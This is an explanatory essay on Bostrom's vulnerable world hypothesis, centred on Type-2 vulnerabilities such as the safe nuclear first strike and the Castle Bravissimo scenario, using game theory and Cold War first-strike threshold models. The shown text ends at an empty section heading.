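# Safe first strikes and Type-2 vulnerabilities in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

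## What is the vulnerable world hypothesis?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological progress will at some point give humanity the means to devastate its own civilization, and that devastation will then be likely unless the world has become far better at policing and at cooperation between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and classified the ways it could come true. Some require a terrorist or a madman, but others require only ordinary governments with understandable reasons to do something ruinous. Bostrom's main example of the second kind is the "safe first strike", a situation in which weapons technology rewards whichever side attacks first.

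People worried about what states might do with new weapons before Bostrom's paper. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes Bertrand Russell, who told the House of Lords in 1945 that making war rare would not be enough. Russell thought that unless the world abolished great wars altogether, the destruction of cities throughout the civilized world was a real probability.

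### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or technology. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, because people are good at drawing balls but cannot put them back. Some peoples have perished because of inventions made elsewhere, as when European ships reached the Americas and Australia, but these inventions don't count as black balls because the civilizations that made them survived.

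The urn image is a simplification, as Bostrom admits. In the basic version, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, but researchers often have some idea of what they are about to find. Bostrom therefore suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour, and replacing the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors reaching in at once. The crowd matters for rivalry between states because one prospector who holds back does not stop the others.

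Stated more exactly, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That phrase describes the present world order by three features:

1. Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
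2. Global governance is limited. No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, for money, power, status or comfort. A few actors, whom Bostrom names the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

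Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" in a narrower sense than Bostrom does. Lechner (2017), in *Anarchy in International Relations*, finds two senses central to the discipline: the lack of a common superior, and the horizontal relation between sovereign states that are nominally equals. Both concern relations between states, whereas Bostrom's notion also covers a state's incomplete control over people within its borders. Even a well-run state fails to prevent every murder, which is bearable only because a murderer can usually kill few people. Bostrom also treats anarchy as a matter of degree, and means the term to be fairly neutral between the rival schools of the discipline. The lack of an authority above states, combined with ordinary self-interest, is enough to create the risk of a first strike between great powers, even without the apocalyptic residual.

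Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. In a world of eight billion people, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom notes that this is more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The economic threshold is also far worse than the Great Depression, which by Bostrom's figures cut world output by at most about 15 per cent, and most countries' economies needed only a few years to regain most of that loss.

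These harms are enormous but fall well short of extinction, and Bostrom chose them for a practical reason. The remedies under discussion, intensive surveillance and strong global governance, are drastic, and people have reasonable objections to them. The catastrophes that would follow from leaving the world as it is need only be bad enough to outweigh those objections. Someone who values living in a sovereign state might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust, even if the holocaust would not kill everyone. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, which requires extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and sets it aside. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, but an argument for this version does not by itself show that humanity will die out.

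### Easy nukes and the four types

Bostrom's opening example is a technology that would let individuals destroy cities. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on it required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that it had instead required only an electric current, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed researchers would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might have been willing to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Extortionists,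 nihilists and curious people would have kept destroying cities until people abandoned them.

In the real world, the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000 if bought as wholesale electricity, according to the scientist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). The bomb stays out of private hands because fissile material is hard to obtain, and nobody in 1933 could have known that this would be the case.

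"Easy nukes" is the model for a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. The harder the technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. Civilization would probably not last long if the same group could spend that year making a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no threat of punishment would deter. Among eight billion people that is over 8,000, and they would not have to coordinate or even know of one another.

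The other three types don't require such people. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, typically states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated actors would use it and cause disaster by accident.

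A vulnerability of any type can open and close. The easy-nukes vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to make nuclear weapons. It closes when protection against nuclear explosions becomes reasonably affordable, or when technological decline leaves people unable to make the weapons. Decline may not be enough if a stock of finished weapons outlasts the knowledge of how to build more. Changes in policing or governance can also stabilize the world against a vulnerability that stays open, by keeping the dangerous capability from causing a catastrophe. If no protective technology is possible and no decline occurs, the world is permanently vulnerable, and only stabilization can keep it safe. Bostrom suspects that protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible in this way. Because stabilization is possible in principle, civilization could survive even if the hypothesis is true.

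### How much Bostrom claims

Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an "open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. He wrote the paper to draw attention to certain considerations, and he warns that they need to be weighed against others before they can settle any policy.

A sceptic has to answer the qualification. One possible reply is that if simple recipes for disaster existed, people would have hit on them by chance long ago. Nielsen points out, however, that chance explores only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while people who understand a subject deeply can steer towards the dangerous ones. Expert opinion from before a discovery is little reassurance either. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, predicted "as an expert in explosives"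 that the atomic bomb would never go off. A single bad forecast does not show how likely the next black ball is, but it does make confident dismissal of the hypothesis harder to defend, and Bostrom claims little more than that.

Nielsen also offers a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic condition. The two hypotheses lie on a continuum, and in *Which Future?* Nielsen (2026) argues that "how vulnerable is the world?" is a better question than whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. The great powers of 1900 could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's existence; by 1960 they plausibly could. Nielsen adds that people's intuitions about vulnerability depend heavily on their professional background and that a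 few examples rarely shift them. Treating vulnerability as a spectrum suits conflict between states particularly well, since a new weapon can make attacking first somewhat more tempting without making it irresistible.

### Two games

The temptation to strike first depends partly on what each government expects the other to do. Game theory offers two simple models of this situation. In both, two players each choose either restraint or defection, which here means arming, racing or attacking, without knowing the other's choice. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, if neither player could do better by changing only its own choice, even though the outcome can be bad for both.

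The first game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the tables below, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 its worst, and A's result comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by restraint. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by restraint. So A should defect whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would be better off with mutual restraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. Trust does not help, because a player who is certain of the other's restraint still gains by defecting.

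The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, comes from exchanging the top two ranks, so that mutual restraint becomes each side's favourite outcome.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The older name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) applied the story to states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The stag stands for cooperation and disarmament, and the abandoned hunter for a state that has disarmed while others kept their weapons. The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual defection, and fear can lead players to the worse one even when both want the better one. A state may suspect that its rival misunderstands the situation or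 cannot control its impulses, and voicing that suspicion gives the rival a reason to defect as well.

The stag hunt can be used to calculate how much confidence restraint requires. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a hunter gets 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for waiting alone. If the partner stays with probability *p*, waiting for the stag is worth 4*p* on average, which is more than the certain 3 only when *p* is above 75 per cent. A hunter who thinks the partner has a 60 per cent chance of staying should therefore go after the hare, even though the partner is more likely than not to stay. The worse the outcome of waiting alone, the higher the probability needed to justify waiting.

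Governments have reasoned in roughly this way without game theory. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built, and Russia would gain an offensive one if it alone built. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted, but Britain would be no worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

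The two games call for different remedies. In an assurance game, convincing each side that the other will hold back may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, either someone has to change the payoffs or the game has to repeat indefinitely, in which case, as Jervis notes, defection is no longer the only rational choice. Repetition can't help if a war destroys one of the players. People often disagree about which game a given rivalry resembles. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for instance, models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all fields. A race is the only stable outcome under some assumptions, but under others both states would rather pause together and hesitate only because they fear the rival will race ahead.

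## What makes a vulnerability Type-2?

In a Type-2 vulnerability, new technology strengthens the incentives for actions that lead to destruction. This can happen even if destruction becomes no easier. Bostrom distinguishes Type-2a, which involves a few powerful actors, from Type-2b, which involves a great many actors who each do slight damage. His formal definition of Type-2a requires a level of technology at which powerful actors can devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, "face incentives to use that ability".

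Besides states, the powerful actors in Type-2a may include a few especially powerful organizations, though in some scenarios there are only two superpowers. In Type-2b the actors may include most of the world's population. In both cases the incentives would move a wide range of normally motivated actors, those who want things like security, money, status and convenience. Global warming would not be a problem if only a tiny fraction of the people able to drive a car chose to. Similarly, it would not matter much that a handful of actors can launch a nuclear first strike if only one in a million such actors would ever choose to. With nine nuclear-armed states, the chance that any of them would choose to would be about one in 110,000.

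In Type-1 vulnerabilities, by contrast, the motive is rare, but the capability is so widespread that one willing person in a million is enough. The astronomer Ćirković writes in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the implications of Bostrom's hypothesis revolve around the apocalyptic residual, the few people with such a motive. Ćirković proposes reducing their number by opposing totalitarianism, which in Ćirković's view radicalizes a significant fraction of them. This focus on the residual suits Type-1 but not Type-2, where the people who do the damage need not belong to it. Eliminating the residual would therefore not make a safe first strike any less tempting.

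Even for Type-1, Bostrom expects little from a smaller residual, and guesses that halving it would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a future technology would be, so the number of willing users needed to devastate civilization could be anywhere from one to many thousands. Halving the residual helps only if that number lies between the new size and the old. If each order of magnitude in the range is equally likely, the chance of this is about 10 per cent for a range of three orders and 5 per cent for a range of six, because a factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. Changing motives could do far more against Type-2a, because so few actors are involved. Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the states facing it had the attitudes towards each other that Finland and Sweden have.

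### The safe first strike

Bostrom's scenario for Type-2a is the Cold War with a few physical facts changed. As in reality, only large, technologically advanced states can make nuclear weapons. In the actual Cold War, both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability by the mid-1960s, meaning that each could retaliate with devastating force after absorbing an attack. Nuclear strategists widely believe that this made the rivalry more stable, since neither side could hope to avoid retaliation by attacking first. Bostrom's changes remove the main ways a state could preserve that capability.

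Missile submarines were the most important of the nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, because an attacker was unlikely to find and sink a whole fleet of them at the outset. Bostrom's first hypothetical change is a technology that makes submarines easy to track.

A state without safe submarines might rely on missiles in hardened silos on land. Bostrom therefore also supposes that nuclear weapons are more fragile, so that each detonation destroys others over a much wider radius. Even in the real world, a state that builds enough silos to be sure of retaliating may also have enough missiles to disarm its rival, which makes the next crisis more dangerous.

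The remaining option is to launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors detect an attack, before the enemy's missiles land. Bostrom's third change makes launches very hard to detect, so a government might learn of an attack only from the explosions.

Bostrom concludes only that ensuring a second-strike capability "might" have been impossible under these conditions. The caution is reasonable, since some bombers kept in the air or missiles moved by road could have survived. The United States briefly kept bombers on airborne alert, but this was very expensive and raised the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack. The Soviet Union did not deploy road-mobile launchers for its intercontinental missiles until 1985.

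If all these protections failed, the side that struck first would destroy the other and come through relatively unscathed. Fallout would still reach the attacker's allies and, to some degree, its own territory, and the world economy would fall into a depression. Bostrom argues that this would be far better than being the target.

In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter restatement of the argument for general readers, Bostrom and van der Merwe explain that a government may feel compelled to strike because its rival's fear might lead the rival to strike first. This can happen even if neither government wants to destroy the other and each knows that the other is merely frightened. How much fear it takes to make an attack worthwhile depends on the payoffs and on each side's estimate of the other. Bostrom and van der Merwe add that the situation would be worse if the weapons were easy to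 hide, because the two sides could not design a trustworthy way to check that both had disarmed, and so could not easily negotiate an end to the danger.

In a second variant, Bostrom imagines that a large-scale nuclear attack could also be highly profitable. The main attraction of a real first strike was relief from the fear of being struck. New manufacturing or energy technology might make physical resources more valuable, or population growth might make farmland vital again. Some scholars of international relations think that conquest has become much less profitable in post-industrial economies and that this has contributed to peace, although others disagree. If the first group is right, a technology that reversed the trend would weaken one of the causes of peace without making any weapon more powerful. The gain could also be political, since a state that had shown itself willing to use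 nuclear weapons might find it easier to coerce others.

The two variants differ in what reassurance can achieve. A government that would strike only out of fear has no reason to do so once it is confident that its rival will hold back, as in the assurance game. A government that expects to gain from conquest may want to attack even a peaceful rival, which is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. Bostrom's definition of Type-2a covers both, so knowing that a vulnerability is Type-2a is not enough to tell whether building trust would help.

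### Many small harms

Bostrom illustrates Type-2b with a scenario called "worse global warming". Forecasts he describes as typical put the rise in average temperature by 2100 at 3 to 4.5 degrees Celsius without significant action to cut emissions. The rise depends partly on climate sensitivity, which measures how much the planet warms when, for example, carbon dioxide in the air doubles. If medium-term sensitivity were several times its actual value, the same emissions might produce a rise of 15 or 20 degrees.

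Other changes would make matters worse. Fossil fuels could have been more abundant and cheaper to extract, and clean energy more expensive. Greenhouse gases could have built up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures rose sharply, giving people no early reason to stop emitting them. Bostrom adds that warming may threaten civilization only if geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset warming, also fails.

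Bostrom points out a flaw in this counterfactual. Carbon dioxide levels were about ten times higher in the Cambrian period than today, so complex life would probably have had trouble evolving on a planet that sensitive to the gas. A less remote example involves industrial chemicals that hardly occur in nature. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are potent greenhouse gases that also destroy ozone, and Bostrom imagines a world where they were useful on a far greater scale, with dramatic but delayed effects on the climate.

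No single actor in a Type-2b scenario can devastate civilization, whereas in Type-2a at least one can. Punishing a state after it launches a disarming nuclear attack is therefore of little use, but emissions take years to accumulate, so governments can penalize polluters after the fact and tolerate a few who escape. Type-2b need not involve economic gain. In another of Bostrom's examples, "runaway mob", a mob kills everyone it meets who refuses to join, so each person has a strong incentive to join, and each new member makes the mob more formidable.

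Bostrom also gives a simple model of how strong the incentive has to be. In it, almost anyone can take some private action that saves a fraction *X* of their annual income, and civilization will be devastated if half the world's population takes it. Few people will take the action if *X* is zero, but more will as *X* rises, and at some value half of them will. Bostrom thinks it plausible that this threshold is small, perhaps less than 1 per cent of income. Making people more altruistic would raise the threshold, but raising it from 1 to 2 per cent would prevent disaster only for technologies whose private benefit lay between those two values.

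The guess of less than 1 per cent rests on how little most people give to global charity. Survey evidence points to a higher figure. Andre, Boneva and colleagues interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* and found that 69 per cent of the world's population would be willing to contribute 1 per cent of their income to climate action. If the same 69 per cent would refuse to take the harmful action to save 1 per cent of their income, only 31 per cent would take it, and civilization would survive.

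That inference is weak, because people can state a willingness to pay in an interview without giving up any money, while charitable giving is something they actually do. But charitable giving may be a poor guide to the willingness to do harm. Bostrom notes that people may accept a much larger sacrifice to avoid contributing to a global harm than to contribute to a global good, so the true threshold could be well above 1 per cent. The model still shows that a society of fairly decent people could destroy itself if the harmful action paid well enough.

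### Castle Bravissimo

In both variants of the safe first strike, somebody intends to cause destruction. Type-2a also covers disasters that nobody intends, which Bostrom illustrates with an example based on two episodes from the history of nuclear weapons.

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, realized that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered further calculations. These indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed this. The physicists' report still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

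The second episode was the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which the United States exploded a new type of hydrogen bomb. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 megatons (range 4 to 8). The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had assumed that only one of the bomb's two main lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction, and the other contributed even more. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He uses the name "Castle Bravissimo" for a possible world in which nuclear explosions do ignite the atmosphere and scientists overlook this as easily as they overlooked the second isotope's contribution.

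The example becomes relevant to Type-2a if the scientists know about the danger. Suppose careful calculations had given a 1 per cent probability that a nuclear explosion would end all life on Earth, and settling the question would have taken another ten years of study. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany was working on a bomb and that a 1 per cent risk might not stop Hitler. They might then have decided to go ahead, to make a Nazi nuclear monopoly less likely.

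A rough calculation shows how this could have seemed reasonable. Suppose the leaders judged a Nazi monopoly to be a tenth as bad as the end of life on Earth. Accepting a 1 per cent risk of ending life would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a Nazi monopoly by more than 10 percentage points. The case for going ahead would be stronger still if the leaders expected Germany to test a bomb anyway. The 1 per cent expresses uncertainty about a fixed physical fact: either nuclear explosions ignite the atmosphere or they do not. If Germany was certain to find out by experiment, American restraint could only postpone the disaster. (Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later suggested that Werner Heisenberg had discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, which may have made Hitler less keen on the bomb. The Americans could not have counted on that.)

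Nobody in this story wants to harm the world, but the leaders take a gamble on behalf of everyone alive, most of whom have no say in it. A risk that one actor's choice imposes on others is called a risk externality, and Bostrom counts it among the "civilization-devastating harms" of Type-2a, so the category extends well beyond weapons and attacks. Bostrom suggests in a note that a race to build superintelligence could have the same structure.

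### Would coordinated actors have gone ahead?

Because the destruction in Castle Bravissimo is accidental, the scenario resembles a Type-0 vulnerability, which Bostrom defines by "inadvertent" devastation. To distinguish Type-0 from Type-2a, he stipulates that "inadvertent" means the disaster came from bad luck, not from a failure of coordination. A vulnerability is Type-0 if the key actors would have used the technology even when adequately coordinated, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the costs. It is Type-2a if they would have held back when coordinated, but each went ahead for fear of the others.

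The same physical disaster can be Type-0 or Type-2a, depending on what people knew beforehand. If nobody had suspected that the atmosphere might ignite, even a united world might have tested the bomb, and the disaster would have been Type-0. If people had known of a 1 per cent risk that would take ten years of study to resolve, a united world would presumably have waited, so a disaster from testing anyway would have been Type-2a. Bostrom regards the original version of Castle Bravissimo as ambiguous because it is unclear how much miscalculation and rivalry each contributed.

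"Surprising strangelets" is meant to be a clearer example of Type-0. In this scenario, a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter, and destroys the planet. Physicists' analyses put the chance of this at practically nil, and Bostrom thinks a hidden flaw in the analysis would be a more likely cause of disaster than bad luck. The test doesn't classify even this case perfectly cleanly, because a better-coordinated world might have built fewer particle accelerators. The officials who fund them may care more about scientific curiosity, and less about safety, than taxpayers do, and governments may also pay for such experiments to compete for prestige.

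The test requires a judgement about a world that never existed, and people will often disagree about the answer. The test is useful because Type-0 and Type-2 vulnerabilities call for different remedies. Better risk assessment can prevent a Type-0 disaster by revealing the hidden danger before anyone acts. In the Type-2a version of Castle Bravissimo, the leaders already know the odds but cannot trust Germany to wait. Bostrom therefore expects little from appeals for voluntary caution when the risk-taker gains a private benefit and the rest of the world shares the risk.

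### Having an incentive and acting on it

Bostrom's definition of Type-2a leaves open how strong the incentives are and whether anyone acts on them. The definition of Type-1 doesn't have this gap, because it requires devastation to be "extremely likely". As one reader observed in a discussion of the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, anyone who calls a technology a Type-1 black ball has already assumed that it devastates civilization by default.

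Read literally, the definition fits the actual Cold War, since both superpowers could devastate civilization and each had some reason to strike first in a crisis. Yet Bostrom presents the safe first strike as a much worse situation than the one they faced. Bostrom and van der Merwe are more careful. They describe the second kind of black ball as a technology that creates "strong incentives" for mass destruction, and write that the superpowers had some incentives to unleash nuclear war but not strong ones. Bostrom's original paper also mentions strong incentives in several places outside the formal definition, so he probably meant the definition to require them.

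Even a strong incentive may not be decisive. Someone who stands to inherit a fortune from an aunt has a strong financial incentive to kill her, but very few heirs commit murder. A government able to launch a safe first strike might hold back because it doubted that the technology would work, or because its leaders were unwilling to kill millions of people. For a Type-2a case to support the vulnerable world hypothesis, ordinary leaders would have to find the incentives to strike stronger than the reasons for restraint.

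Similarly, the definition of Type-2b does not say how many people give in to the incentive, but the income example helps by linking the size of the reward to the share of the population that takes it. Among billions of people, that share is fairly predictable. Bostrom offers no comparable link for states. With only two or three governments involved, the outcome may depend on one leader's temperament, which makes it hard to argue that devastation is extremely likely.

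The word "safe" appears in the nickname but not in the definition. Going ahead in Castle Bravissimo is neither safe for anyone nor an attack. The nuclear scenario depends on whether a government believes that striking is safer than waiting, and that belief can be false. Cold War planners largely ignored nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, so an attacker might have expected to survive a war that would have ruined it.

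The more cleanly a first strike disarms the enemy, the safer it is for the attacker, but the less obvious it is that the strike would devastate civilization. The Soviet Union had roughly 280 million people in the mid-1980s, under 6 per cent of the world's population, so its complete destruction would not by itself have reached Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. To count as civilizational devastation, a successful strike would also have had to cause mass deaths elsewhere, for example through nuclear winter, or a long collapse of the world economy.

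In a gamble such as Castle Bravissimo, a 1 per cent chance of disaster meets the definition of Type-2a, but it is far from making disaster extremely likely. The risk can add up if states keep taking such gambles. The chance of disaster is about 50 per cent after 69 independent gambles at 1 per cent each, and about 90 per cent after 230. But once one nuclear explosion has failed to ignite the atmosphere, further explosions of the same kind add almost no risk. Reaching those totals would therefore take a series of different dangerous technologies, or a single one whose risk returns with each use.

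The remaining premise is that states would fail to cooperate to remove the danger. Bostrom states it separately from the definition and calls it plausible because states have often failed to solve easier collective action problems. The history of war also shows that they often fail, but frequent failure is not enough to support the hypothesis. Devastation is extremely likely only if cooperation almost always fails, or if the danger lasts long enough for one failure to become nearly certain. Governments have sometimes cooperated successfully, and Bostrom cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, as an example. But a government that gave up CFCs did not have to fear that a rival that kept them would destroy it. That fear is what makes cooperation difficult when a safe first strike is possible.

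## When does it pay to strike first?

The worse it is to be struck first than to strike first, the less fear of attack it takes to make a first strike worthwhile. Strategists worked this out around 1960 with the American and Soviet arsenals in mind, and Bostrom draws on their work when he describes the safe first strike.

### A threshold for striking

Suppose a state can either wait or strike, and count continued peace as zero. If the state waits, its rival attacks with probability *p*, and the state then loses *L*. If it strikes, it pays a cost *k*, which includes whatever retaliation the rival can still manage, and it makes a gain *b*, which may be zero. Waiting costs *pL* on average and striking costs *k* − *b*, so striking pays when

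*p* > (*k* − *b*) / *L*.

The table gives three cases in which *L* is 100.

| Case | *k* | *b* | Striking pays when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure retaliation | 95 | 0 | above 95 per cent |
| Safe strike | 5 | 0 | above 5 per cent |
| Safe and profitable strike | 5 | 10 | anything, even zero |

With secure retaliation, the attacker suffers almost as much as the victim, so a government would strike first only if it were nearly certain of being attacked. Powell (1989) explains in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* that a state that expects terrible retaliation may still see a pre-emptive strike as "the least of evils" if war seems likely enough. If *k* is larger than *L*, no probability of attack justifies striking first. When the strike is safe, a one-in-twenty chance of being attacked is enough to justify it.

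Daniel Ellsberg derived the same threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), written at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, and called it the "critical risk". He wanted the United States to raise the Soviet Union's critical risk by making American forces harder to destroy, for example with submarines and mobile missiles. If American forces were extremely vulnerable, a Soviet strike could be rational even when the signs of an American attack were very ambiguous, and any warning system produces such signs from time to time.

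Ellsberg also showed how a weapon meant to deter an attack could instead encourage one. A well-planned Soviet attack could have destroyed unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe, so they would have done little to punish it. But they would have been useful in an American first strike, so they would have raised *L* for the Soviet Union while barely changing *k*. With invented figures, if *k* is 50 and *L* rises from 100 to 200, the threshold falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The missiles would also have made striking first more attractive to the United States, giving Soviet leaders reason to raise their estimate of *p*.

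This is an instance of what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis argues that the dilemma depends most on how much a state would lose if it were exploited, which corresponds to *L*. States are usually much harder to destroy than people, so they can often safely wait to see what a rival does. When defence is easier than attack, a state that fears its rival can also protect itself without alarming other states.

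Jervis illustrates the difference with the armies and navies of 1914. Both sides believed that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization and win an insurmountable advantage, so both felt strong pressure to attack. Nobody believed this about fleets, because mines, submarines and coastal fortifications protected ships in harbour, and each navy prepared to defend itself. The generals were wrong, as trenches and machine guns soon showed, but they acted on the values of *k* and *L* they believed in.

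The model assumes that whoever decides to strike lands the first blow. If both sides might strike at once, with an even chance of either landing first, the threshold for a safe strike rises from 5 to about 9.5 per cent, because a government that decides to strike may still be hit first. The result also depends on the period considered. A rival with a 1 per cent chance of attacking each year has a more than 5 per cent chance of attacking within six years, but a government that waits this year can still strike next year, when it may know more. The model also gives no weight to deaths on the other side.

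Governments are also not single calculating minds. Ellsberg wanted waiting to be better than striking by a wide margin, because estimates could be wrong, circumstances could change and subordinates could act without authority. He described the framework as "at most" a way to raise useful questions, but added that policymakers who rejected such frameworks as too simple tended to rely on cruder ones.

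### How fear feeds on itself

So far *p* has been fixed, but it depends on the rival, who is making the same calculation. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, or that the other fears being shot. Schelling had already set out the problem in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), where he examined whether a small suspicion between two rational players could grow in this way until it led to war.

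In the simplest version of Schelling's model, the danger from mutual fear appears at a threshold rather than growing gradually. Schelling gave each player a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by mistake, and let both players know both chances. Peace was worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. With these values, a player does better by attacking once the rival's chance of a senseless attack is above 50 per cent. If both chances are 20 per cent, neither player chooses to attack, and fear of the other's fear adds no danger. If one chance is 80 per cent and the other 20 per cent, both attack, because the steadier player attacks to forestall the erratic one, who expects this and chooses to attack too.

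The same jump can occur at a much lower level of risk when strikes are safe. Suppose A and B both have a threshold of 5 per cent, each knows this, and each has a 4 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. Neither has a reason to strike, and each knows that the other has none. If B's chance of a mistake rises to 6 per cent, A has a reason to strike. B knows A's threshold, so B is now almost certain that A will attack and tries to strike first. The rise of two percentage points has made war nearly certain. Under secure retaliation, with a threshold of 95 per cent, the same rise would not have changed either side's decision.

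High thresholds can rule out such a war. Powell (2009), in *Stability and the lack of control*, identifies a large class of games in which a general nuclear exchange never happens, even though striking first has significant advantages. With *M* superpowers, a crisis is completely stable if the threshold is above (*M* − 1)/*M*, which is 50 per cent for two powers and about 67 per cent for three. With two powers, the chance that A strikes first and the chance that B does cannot both be above 50 per cent, so at least one government faces a risk below the threshold and will not strike. Once the other government realizes this, it has no reason to strike either. A threshold of 5 per cent is far too low for this guarantee, though that alone does not make war certain.

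Schelling did find gradual spirals when he changed the assumptions. People who shoot out of nervousness rather than calculation can frighten each other into shooting. A committee that decides by vote can behave similarly, because more members favor striking first as the danger of attack grows.

Warning systems can produce the same effect even when governments are rational. A system may miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will accept more false alarms. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so its rival has reason to accept more false alarms too. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 1 per cent plus half of the other side's chance. Both settle at 2 per cent. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead, both settle at 10 per cent,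 twice the threshold for a safe strike.

Bostrom's scenario partly removes this mechanism, because governments that cannot detect launches would not mistake something harmless, such as a seagull, for a launch. They would have to judge the danger from vaguer signs, such as spies' reports, which might be enough to prompt a strike if the threshold is 5 per cent.

Governments may also frighten a rival on purpose. Gavin (2026) notes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that Schelling recommended this even while helping to develop the theory of stability. In a memo that President Kennedy read during the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling argued that the purpose of using nuclear weapons would be to "pose a higher level of risk to the enemy", not to win the battle. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later objected that if each side answered with a larger salvo, somebody would eventually decide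 to take advantage of striking first instead. The threshold model supports Nitze's worry, because where a strike is safe, a threat that impresses a rival is only slightly weaker than one that makes attacking worthwhile.

### Fear and gain

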